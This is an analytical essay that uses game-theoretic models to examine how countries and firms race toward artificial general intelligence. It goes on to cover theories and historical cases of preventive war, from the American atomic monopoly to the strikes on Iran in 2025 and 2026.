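*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that have not yet begun to rush. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both countries suffer a loss c unless both choose the normal pace.

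Say A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. If both hold back, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 80 − c, so it has no reason to do so if c is above 20. In general, mutual restraint is stable when c > (0.5 − x)(A − B), that is, when the expected harm exceeds what a country would otherwise gain by accelerating alone.

But if the other country accelerates, a country loses c whatever it does. It gets 60 − c by accelerating too and 40 − c by holding back, so c cancels out, as in Tan's analysis, and the country should accelerate however large c is. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues ask whether a race will begin, whereas Tan assumes that the opponent is already accelerating. The two results can therefore both be right, and the risk of a disaster that would have kept two countries from starting a race may not stop them once they are in it.

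The RAND model treats the danger as the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. If a second country's acceleration added more than 20 to the expected harm, that country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated. They also extend the model to many rounds, and AGI could arrive in any of them. In that version, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the normal pace brings good returns in the meantime.

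#### Trusting the other side to stop

When c is large, neither country wants to accelerate unless it expects the other to. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for this reason. They argue that the beliefs which might motivate the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. Some company leaders describe their position in similar terms. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

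In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms whose research may trigger a disaster that ends both their profits. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, and knows that the other is rational, the race ends at a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will also want to stop once no one is chasing it. But if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that never stops, both race until the disaster happens. If each has a middling level of trust that the other would stop, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and either outcome is stable.

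#### Holding back alone

A leader may even have a reason to hold back while its rival presses on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. Each can pause or race. In the model, the chance of disaster is 15% if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused.

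In one case covered by Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the winner takes all, there is little technological uncertainty, and the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. Both sides then race if the harm from a disaster would be less than about 1.4 times the value of a safe win. If the harm would be between 1.4 and 3.6 times that value, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6 times, both pause. If the two sides are instead level, they are sure to pause only when the harm would be above about 8.9 times that value. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, it is stable for both to race and also for both to pause.

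In this model the frontrunner's own restraint makes a disaster less likely, which is impossible in Tan's. When the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, the frontrunner still wins about 62% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 15% to about 6%. But a country that had stopped developing superintelligence could not build it first, so the pause in the formulas is closer to slow, careful development. The results therefore support that kind of development better than they support a moratorium. A frontrunner that stopped completely would leave development to the laggard, which is the situation Tan describes.

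In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can also reduce the danger by pausing. The risk depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a follower adds no risk until it takes the lead. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing forever is not stable, because the leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows down. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or pace themselves. If they pace themselves, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does.

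That is a large sacrifice for a leader, since it gives up its entire lead. In one numerical example from the middle range, a leader that slows down until a rival that never slows down draws level earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.345 if it races throughout. The difference is small, but it makes slowing down a mistake unless the rival will slow down too. The leader also keeps racing if safety research is too far behind, because the wait would be too long. Faster progress in safety research, greater patience and, as in the previous section's example, concern for other people's losses all make pacing easier to sustain.

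#### The laggard's choice

In the range where Roussel and colleagues' frontrunner pauses alone, the danger comes from the laggard. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before they have learned to minimise the risks, reaches a similar conclusion. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, but one that is bitterly hostile and fairly close may use it sooner. A leader's restraint is therefore safest when its lead is large, and most likely to fail when a determined rival is almost level but needs to take risks to win.

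Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about the United States and China. In Root's basic game, both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as does the possibility of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. Repetition helps in Abraham and colleagues' model if restraint brings large benefits along the way, so it evidently helps in some cases but not all.

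### Making the deployer pay, or sharing the prize

Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives. His target is the value at which deployment would be worthwhile for the two racers together. They lose a combined 200 in a failure, so with the numbers above, V must exceed (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5.

One remedy is liability. Before deploying, a racer would deposit a large sum with an independent custodian, and would forfeit it by deploying without a safety certificate from an independent body. The follower pays nothing, so this cost doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the liability must be twice D, here 200, to raise the threshold to 62.5. A smaller liability of 50 would still help, since racers would deploy only above 25.

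Under Tan's formula, the deployer pays only if its system fails, which happens 20% of the time. But under the scheme he describes, a racer without a certificate would lose its deposit whether or not anything went wrong. A certain loss of 40 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 200, so the deposit could be much smaller than the formula gives. It would still be impossibly large if D meant global ruin. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of such a disaster, and thinks liability would work best against severe accidents that the world would survive.

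The other remedy is to share the prize. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of V again raises the threshold to 62.5, where both sides expect to break even. If the follower is guaranteed half, neither side has any reason to go first. One way to arrange this is a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share very large profits from AI.

Both remedies are least effective in the most dangerous races. No regulator can collect a deposit from both American and Chinese developers, and a liability that bound only one side would make the other more likely to deploy first. A company or state that expected to dominate the world might also decide that this was worth losing the deposit. A windfall clause has a similar weakness, because nobody could force a winner that powerful to share.

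Sharing the prize also does little to slow a leader that hurries because it distrusts its rival's safety. If the rival's safety is 0.7, a 40% share leaves the leader's threshold at zero, because the leader is trying to prevent a disaster and would do so even for a smaller prize. A liability of 200 raises the threshold to 50. The leader could also remove the reason for its distrust by helping its rival become safer. If its methods raised the rival's safety to 0.8, the saviour premium would disappear.

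*The IAEA Solution* examines a related bargain, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside authority to enforce it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether it can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

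## Why might a state strike before its advantage fades?

In the models in the last two sections, the leader can either deploy its system or keep working on it. A state that is losing its lead can also start a preventive war, and political scientists have tried to explain why it would when war is so destructive.

### How a closing window leads to war

In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera argues that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. He distinguishes the window of opportunity from the window of vulnerability, which a state faces if it will soon be unable to defend itself. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both. Some windows last for years, as when a rival's economy is growing faster, and others last for weeks, as when one army mobilizes before another.

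A declining state that doesn't want a preventive war may still take bigger risks in a crisis, because a war now would be less bad than a war later. Van Evera describes how hawks in such states present a crisis as a useful test, arguing that a rival that fights over a provocation today would have fought later anyway. The argument is weak, since a state that fights back when provoked might never have started a war itself.

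Van Evera argues that the rising state's wish to wait doesn't cancel out the declining state's incentive to strike, because a window also makes disputes harder to settle. The declining state distrusts the rising state's promises because it will soon be too weak to enforce them. The rising state hides its grievances to avoid provoking an attack, so diplomats can't address them. The rising state may also strike first if it expects an attack and sees an advantage in moving early. Even if power shifts peacefully, the stronger state may demand privileges to match its new power, and the weaker one may refuse.

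Leaders also hurry when their state's advantage is about to fade. They cut negotiations short and leave assumptions unexamined, as Japan's leaders did in 1941 when they chose war without seriously discussing whether they could win. Haste is especially dangerous for a state with an immature weapon, because it has less time to find out whether the weapon works.

The size of a window depends partly on how easy conquest is. Suppose a state's forces fall from twice its rival's to half. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, neither side can conquer the other before or after the change, so there is no window. Van Evera also considers windows less dangerous if the declining state can find allies or rebuild its strength, or if the two states have little to fight about.

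### What makes the motive stronger

In his 1987 article, Levy says the strength of the preventive motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win now with acceptable losses. But a better chance of winning doesn't always strengthen the motive. A state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing rival faces no immediate threat, so it has less reason to attack.

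In his later work, Levy adds that a permanent decline is more likely to lead to war than a temporary one, and that a rapid decline leaves less time to find another solution. A state considering a limited strike on one weapons programme also has to ask how quickly the rival could rebuild, since a delay of a few years may not be worth the risk.

Levy cites evidence that people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, which could make the leaders of a declining state too willing to gamble. But elected politicians may have reason to wait, because they bear the blame for a war they start and can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. Levy thinks the balance between these pressures often depends on a leader's personality and attitude to risk, which are hard to measure even in a single historical case.

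### Why the two sides can't agree on a deal

War destroys things both sides value, so both would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising side can't bind itself not to use its future strength, so its rival has no reason to believe a promise of restraint.

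In a two-period example with illustrative numbers, a leader and its rival are dividing something worth 100 in each period. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 20. The leader has a 0.8 chance of winning in the first period but only a 0.3 chance in the second.

If the leader fights now, it expects

0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140.

The rival's expected payoff is 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20. Both would do better under a peaceful deal that gave the leader 75 and the rival 25 in each period, for totals of 150 and 50.

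But the leader can't rely on getting 75 again in the second period. A war then would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 to the leader, so the rival can offer it 10 and keep 90. Even if the leader gets the whole 100 in the first period, peace is worth at most 110 to it, compared with 140 for fighting now, so it fights. If its later chance of winning were 0.6 instead of 0.3, it could expect 40 in the second period, and peace could be worth as much as war.

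In Fearon's account, the leader fights because it fears the terms of the later peace, not because it expects the rival to attack. Fearon stresses that this can happen even when both sides agree about who would win and understand each other's motives perfectly. In Levy's 1987 account, by contrast, the motive depends partly on how likely a later war is. If Fearon is right, a rival can't remove the motive just by proving that it will never attack.

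The rival could remove the leader's reason to attack by limiting its own growth. If the leader's later chance of winning stayed at 0.6, the rival would get 60 in the second period, much more than the 20 it expects if the leader attacks. Fearon suggests that European states once did something like this when states that gained territory let others make compensating gains.

#### If the leader has more say over the terms

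The leader's 10 in the second period assumes that the rival dictates terms once it is stronger. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) analyses a version in which the declining side makes the offers. In the example, the rival could expect 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 from a war in the second period, so the leader could offer it 50 and keep 50. Peace is then worth up to 150 to the leader, and it has no reason to fight. If the two sides split the difference between 10 and 50, the leader gets 30 and peace is worth 130, so the leader still fights.

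Powell also shows that bargaining must fail, even if the declining side gets the best terms it can, when the amount the rising side can expect from a war grows by more than the war would waste. In the example, the rival can expect 20 from a war now and 50 from a war later. That increase of 30 is less than the 40 a war would waste, so the two sides can still avoid war. If the leader's later chance of winning were only 0.1, the rival could expect 70 from a later war. The increase would then be 50, and the leader would attack even if it could set the terms.

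This condition depends on how much power shifts from one round of bargaining to the next, so a sudden decline is more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size. In a gradual decline, the two sides can adjust their bargain in small steps. Powell finds the same condition in pre-emptive wars and in disputes over sources of power, such as strategic territory.

The decision also depends on whether war does one-time or permanent damage. If the example had four later periods instead of one, with the rival dictating terms in all of them, the leader would attack whenever its later chance of winning was below 0.75, because a one-time loss of 20 matters less when there is more to win. But in Powell's model, war permanently destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If it destroys a fifth, and both sides care about the distant future almost as much as the present, the leader attacks only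 if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

### When a real window isn't worth using

Now suppose the leader's advantage comes from a new weapon that often fails, so its chance of winning today is 0.6 instead of 0.8. War now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 20 = 100, while peace is still worth 110. The leader is better off accepting its decline, even though it knows its chance of winning will soon halve. With these numbers, it should attack only if its chance of winning today is above 0.65.

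An immature weapon can also make an early war more damaging for the leader. If the leader's chance of winning were still 0.8 but accidents with the weapon raised its losses in a war now from 20 to more than 50, it should again choose peace.

A leader that gets less from peace is willing to attack with a worse weapon. If the leader were getting only 60 in the first period and the rival refused to offer more, peace would be worth 70, and the leader would attack with any chance of winning above 0.45. So a leader that is already unhappy may be less willing to wait for its engineers to improve the weapon than one that is comfortable now but afraid of the future.

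In practice, the leader has to estimate these chances. Van Evera argues that many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the states that started them, because the window was too small to use or didn't exist. A leader can make this mistake in two ways:

- It may overestimate its present strength. If it believes that its chance today is 0.8 when it is really 0.6, it gives up a peace worth 110 for a war worth 100.
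- It may exaggerate its coming decline. If it believes that its later chance is 0.3 when it is really 0.7, it gives up a peace worth 150 for a war worth 140.

An untested weapon makes the first mistake easier. But a lost war doesn't prove that there was no window. A leader with an 80% chance of winning will lose one time in five, even if attacking is its best choice. Van Evera's argument is more convincing where leaders never examined their chances than where they weighed them, attacked and lost. He doesn't settle why leaders so often see windows that aren't there.

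### If the rival chooses whether to grow stronger

In the example, the leader's decline is certain and nobody chooses it. That may be a fair description of decline caused by a rival's fast economic growth. But Debs and Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can decide not to make.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning today is again 0.8 and falls to 0.3 only if the rival builds a new weapon. If the rival doesn't build it, the leader gets 100 now and 60 later. That is more than the 140 it expects from war, so it doesn't attack, and the rival gets 40. If the rival starts building openly, the leader attacks before the weapon is ready, and the rival can expect only 20. The threat of preventive war therefore deters the rival from building, and the leader never has to carry it out.

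If the rival can build in secret, it can hope to finish the weapon before the leader finds out and get 90, minus the weapon's cost. The leader knows this and has to guess whether the rival is building. It expects 160 from peace if it is sure the rival isn't, and 0.5 less for each percentage point of probability that the rival is, so it attacks if it thinks that probability is above 40%. At 45%, it would attack even though the rival was probably building nothing. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that states may strike without conclusive evidence. In Monteiro's summary, *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, a preventive war over this kind of shift requires uncertainty about whether the other side is investing.

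The leader still fears the weapon because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. Whether this commitment problem leads to war depends on the quality of information. Good information helps prevent war only if the leader's threat to attack is believable. If the leader's own weapon is immature and gives it only a 0.6 chance of winning today, attacking is worth 100 and tolerating the build-up is worth 110, so the leader will not attack and the rival can build in full view.

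Some kinds of uncertainty make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models in which states know what is coming. The 40% threshold explains why uncertainty can prevent some wars and cause others. A leader that would attack if its decline were certain holds back if it thinks decline is only 30% likely. But if a leader can't see that its rival is building nothing, it may attack when it would otherwise have stayed at peace.

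### Using the time to improve the weapon

These models leave out a leader that can use its time to improve its own weapon instead of striking. Levy mentions building up arms as an alternative to preventive war, along with finding allies and reviving the economy. But his 1987 article studies the preventive motive on its own, though he acknowledges that a complete theory would need to include the alternatives.

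Adding this option to the example can reverse the leader's choice. Suppose the leader has a 0.6 chance of winning today, and its later chance will be 0.3 if it does nothing but 0.7 if its engineers keep working on its weapon. If the work is cheap, waiting is worth 150 (100 now and 50 later), while attacking at once is worth 100. Even with a 0.8 chance today, the leader would have no reason to attack as long as further work could keep its later chance above 0.6.

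But the rival may attack before the engineers finish. If the leader's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.7, the rival's will fall from 0.4 to 0.3, making the rival the declining side. The rival can expect 0.4 × 200 − 20 = 60 from attacking now, but only 50 from peace if the leader takes everything in the first period. The leader could prevent the attack by giving up a little more than 10 in the first period, and would still end up with almost 140. The leader might prefer to hide the work, but then the rival has to guess how fast the weapon is improving and may attack on suspicion.

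## How often have states attacked because a window was closing?

The theories in the last section explain why a declining state might gain by attacking. Researchers' estimates of how often this happens range from almost never to about a third of wars, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### Counting the wars

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow took up this question in *Windows of opportunity: do states jump through them?* (1984), when American hawks feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack, and might be tempted to try. Lebow relied on case histories and doubted that an opportunity is enough to make leaders start a war.

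Lebow compiled a data set of wars since 1648. In *The Past and Future of War*, he concludes from it that rising, great and dominant powers have rarely gone to war mainly for security or material gain, and have fought far more often for standing, or rank among other states. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), he attributes only 19 of 94 wars to security. Preventive wars should be among those 19, though another scholar might judge the motives differently.

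Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) counts only pre-emptive wars, in which the attacker thinks the other side is about to strike. Reiter identifies three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's war with its Arab neighbours in 1967. He says such wars are rare partly because a state that shoots first looks like the aggressor and may lose support it needs.

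Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, gets a much higher figure by counting both kinds of war together. He uses databases covering the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, which record who attacked first and which states wanted to overturn the existing order. He assumes that a state content with that order would attack only because it feared an imminent attack or a shift in power.

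| Attacker | Defender | Wars | Pre-emptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Wants change | 15 | Yes |
| Content | Content | 2 | Probably |
| Wants change | Wants change | 9 | Perhaps |
| Wants change | Content | 53 | No |

The share is therefore between 19% and 33%. To narrow the range, Lindley compares the two sides' power, using an index of population, industry and military strength. In the 15 clear cases the attacker had on average 45% of the two sides' combined power, while in the 53 wars of ambition it had 70%. The average for the 11 doubtful wars falls in between, at a level Lindley would expect if about eight of them were pre-emptive or preventive. That makes 23 wars out of 79, or 29%.

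This estimate treats weakness as a sign of a preventive attack. But a state with a temporary lead would attack while it was still strong, so Lindley's method could easily misclassify it. The method also excludes any attack by an ambitious state on a contented one, even if the attacker chose its moment because its advantage was fading. But it counts the American war in Vietnam as pre-emptive or preventive, which Lindley admits many analysts would question. If Reiter's count of three pre-emptive wars is roughly right, either most of Lindley's 23 are preventive or his rule is too broad.

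The attackers in the 15 clear cases won 47% of their wars, compared with 57% to 66% for the ambitious attackers, depending on the database. That fits Van Evera's view that many preventive wars end badly, but 15 wars are too few to prove it.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A nuclear programme is a better test of how states respond to a closing window, because the enemies of a country building its first bomb face something close to a deadline. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) gathered cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They count a state as having seriously considered an attack if, for example, its leader authorised a strike that never happened or asked another country to help with one, so their data include some cases in which no attack took place.

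Fuhrmann and Kreps find that a state is more likely to attack, or to consider it, if it has a history of violent conflict with the country building the bomb. Attacks are also more likely if that country is highly authoritarian or has very different foreign policy interests. The coefficient on violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. A later team reproduced the result using the original data and code, but did not check whether it holds under different assumptions.

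In the 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenge the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. They find that states accept major consequences if the threat seems serious enough.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes the cases individually. States have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, mostly during wars already under way. Some of those attacks had little to do with a closing window. For example, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. Peacetime attacks are much rarer and include Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and American missile strikes on Iraq in the 1990s.

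States also considered several attacks that they did not carry out. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but got no encouragement. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk a war over North Korea's programme, then reached a diplomatic deal instead.

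Fuhrmann attributes several of these decisions to fear of the consequences. India feared condemnation, and American officials thought the military consequences of bombing China or North Korea would be too severe. This seems to contradict the statistical finding that such consequences don't deter states, but the data count a state as having considered an attack even if it rejected the idea on those grounds. Such fears may do little to keep leaders from planning attacks but still stop them from carrying them out.

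### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had one of the clearest temporary leads in a new weapon. It dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. Even then, the United States stayed far ahead for years.

The table shows how many bombs each side had. The American figures come from declassified government records, and the Soviet ones are later estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group.

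| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

For the first few years, even these small American numbers overstate what the United States could have used. The bombs were not kept assembled, and it took 39 men more than two days to put one together. In 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them. David Lilienthal, the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled visiting the Los Alamos laboratory in early 1947 and finding perhaps one bomb with a good chance of working. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs.

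The crews weren't ready either. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered its bombers to make a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. No crew completed the mission as planned.

The military also did not expect the bombs to win a war quickly. In May 1949 a committee of officers reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, on a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee concluded that the attack would do enormous damage but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

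#### Who wanted to attack

Some prominent people argued for using the American atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country except its firm allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, favoured attacking the Soviet Union immediately.

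Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950. That August, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, suggested in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel peace. A few days later, General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The government disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson. Truman said in a radio address that the United States did not believe in preventive war, which he called a weapon of dictators.

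#### Misjudging the Soviet bomb

American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's chief scientific advisers, warned that another country could catch up in three or four years, but Groves thought the Soviet Union would need closer to twenty. In July 1948 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. It repeated those dates in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

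A president who trusted the CIA's best guess and planned to strike in the last year of the monopoly would have been about three years too late. The CIA's mistake made waiting look safer than it was. American planners also credited the Soviet army with far more fighting strength than later research suggests it had, which made an attack look more dangerous and waiting safer by comparison. The leaders Van Evera describes tend to see windows that don't exist, but the Americans underestimated both how strong their position was and how quickly it would change.

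#### After the Soviet test

*NSC-68*, a secret strategy paper, was the government's most important response to the new situation. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that wrote it between February and April 1950. They estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to do serious damage to the United States in a surprise attack. They considered a preventive war but rejected it, partly because bombing probably wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender and many Americans would find such a war repugnant. They recommended a rapid military build-up instead, and the Korean War led Congress to fund it.

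In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), a study of American strategy from 1949 to 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg finds that officials worried constantly about losing their nuclear advantage, and that ideas close to preventive war were more widespread inside the government than historians had assumed. He also argues that American weakness encouraged caution in 1950 and 1951, when leaders wanted to avoid a showdown until the military build-up had taken effect. By 1953 they were more willing to escalate the war in Korea.

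In September 1953 Dwight Eisenhower, who had become president that year, wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the arms race continued indefinitely, the United States might have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to provoke a war before the Soviet threat grew too large. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected strongly. Eisenhower rejected the idea, and by the end of the year official policy ruled out preventive war. He told a group of officers that even a complete victory would leave a starving, ungoverned wasteland from central Europe to the Pacific, and asked what anyone would do with it.

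### Did the immature arsenal cause the restraint?

The shortage of bombs probably made it easier for Truman to reject preventive war before 1949, and his officers doubted that even many more would be enough. An attack would also have risked losing Western Europe, which American policy was meant to protect.

Something besides the shortage must have held American presidents back, though. The stockpile grew tenfold between 1949 and 1954, and the bombers and crews became much better, yet two presidents still declined to attack. The better weapons may have made an attack more tempting, since Trachtenberg shows that officials discussed the idea seriously as the arsenal grew.

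Part of the answer may be that the Soviet arsenal was growing too. The United States had about 60 times as many bombs as the Soviet Union in 1950 and about 11 times as many in 1954. The American arsenal had grown enormously in those four years, but by 1954 even a crippled Soviet Union might have destroyed several European or American cities. A leader can therefore use its lead to make a weapon reliable, only to find that its rival has become able to retaliate.

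Moral objections, the need for allies and Eisenhower's question about what to do with a ruined Soviet Union would have weighed against a preventive war whatever weapons the United States had. No one can say exactly how much each mattered, but there is no good evidence that Truman wanted a preventive war and put it off until he had more bombs. The United States is therefore a strong example of a leader letting a window close, but a weaker example of one waiting to strike with a better weapon.

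### Two other states that held back

In the early 1960s the prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President John F. Kennedy. According to Fuhrmann, Kennedy's options included using Taiwanese saboteurs and even small nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop the programme or tolerate American action against it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

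After Kennedy's death, a State Department study argued that a few Chinese bombs would barely change the military balance, because China could not use them without inviting destruction. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the following month.

In 1969 the Soviet Union was in a similar position, except that China already had nuclear weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders were planning a strike or trying to frighten China into negotiating. China agreed to talks that autumn, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

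### States that attacked

#### Germany in 1914

German generals feared that Russia would be too strong to defeat once it finished a major expansion of its army, due in 1917. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign minister that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a chance of winning.

At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Moltke wanted war "the sooner the better", but Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for an 18-month delay. The Kiel Canal, which linked the Baltic to the North Sea, was still too narrow for Germany's newest battleships. The widened canal opened in June 1914, a few weeks before the war began.

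The historian Fritz Fischer took the meeting as evidence that Germany's leaders had planned the war and waited until they were ready. His critics reply that few concrete preparations followed it. Many also think that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was gambling on a short war between Austria and Serbia that the other powers would stay out of. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads responsibility for the war across several governments. Reiter counts the war as pre-emptive because of the rush to mobilise. Fear of Russia's growth clearly influenced some German leaders, but scholars still dispute whether it caused the war.

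#### Japan in 1941

Japan's decline was easier to measure. In late 1941 its navy was about 70% as large as America's, and its planners expected the ratio to fall to about 30% by 1944 because the United States was building so many ships. The United States had cut off oil exports to Japan that summer, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had enough oil for about two years, or less if it went to war, so waiting would steadily weaken the fleet it already had.

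Japan could have avoided war with the United States by giving up much of its conquest of China, but its leaders refused. Japan was already the weaker side when it used its window to attack. The American economy was many times larger, and Japan's leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to settle.

#### Israel in 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, acted then partly because he believed that the reactor would soon be operating, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material over the city. He also faced an election three weeks later and feared that his opponent would not order the raid.

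Iraq had one main facility, so Israel could do great damage with a single raid, which killed 11 people. Fuhrmann says the raid's overall effectiveness is still debated. Critics argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making a bomb and that the attack made Saddam Hussein more committed to getting one. The raid did not end the rivalry that had made the reactor seem dangerous, and Iraq went on to pursue a larger secret programme.

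#### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Writing in 2012, Fuhrmann thought an attack was much less likely to succeed in Iran than in Iraq or Syria. He noted that an attacker would probably have to destroy several facilities, and that Iran might retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there nine days later. By then Iran had enriched a large stock of uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the level used in weapons. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could build a bomb within months, although American intelligence agencies had reported in March that it was not building one.

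Israel also had an unusual opportunity. It had damaged Iran's air defences in 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and it could expect both to recover. So Israel had both a fear about the future and a temporary advantage, which together make the strongest case for acting early. The first attack did not end the conflict, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months later, on 28 February 2026.

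### What separates the attackers from the rest

The table compares what leaders seem to have expected in each case.

| Case | If they waited | If they attacked | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Loss of monopoly, but a growing arsenal | World war, with Western Europe at risk | Waited |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | A small hostile nuclear force | Condemnation and perhaps war in Asia | Waited |
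| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A growing nuclear force next door | Perhaps a long war with a nuclear power | Waited |
| Germany, 1914 | A Russian army too strong to beat | A chance of quick victory in a large war | Attacked |
| Japan, 1941 | No oil and a much weaker navy | A small chance of a favourable settlement | Attacked |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | A possible threat to national survival | Condemnation, but little risk of a large war | Attacked |
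| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | A possible Iranian bomb and recovering defences | Retaliation by a weakened opponent | Attacked |

The size of the expected decline doesn't distinguish the states that attacked from those that waited. The United States waited even though it was about to lose its nuclear monopoly, a bigger change than many that have led to war.

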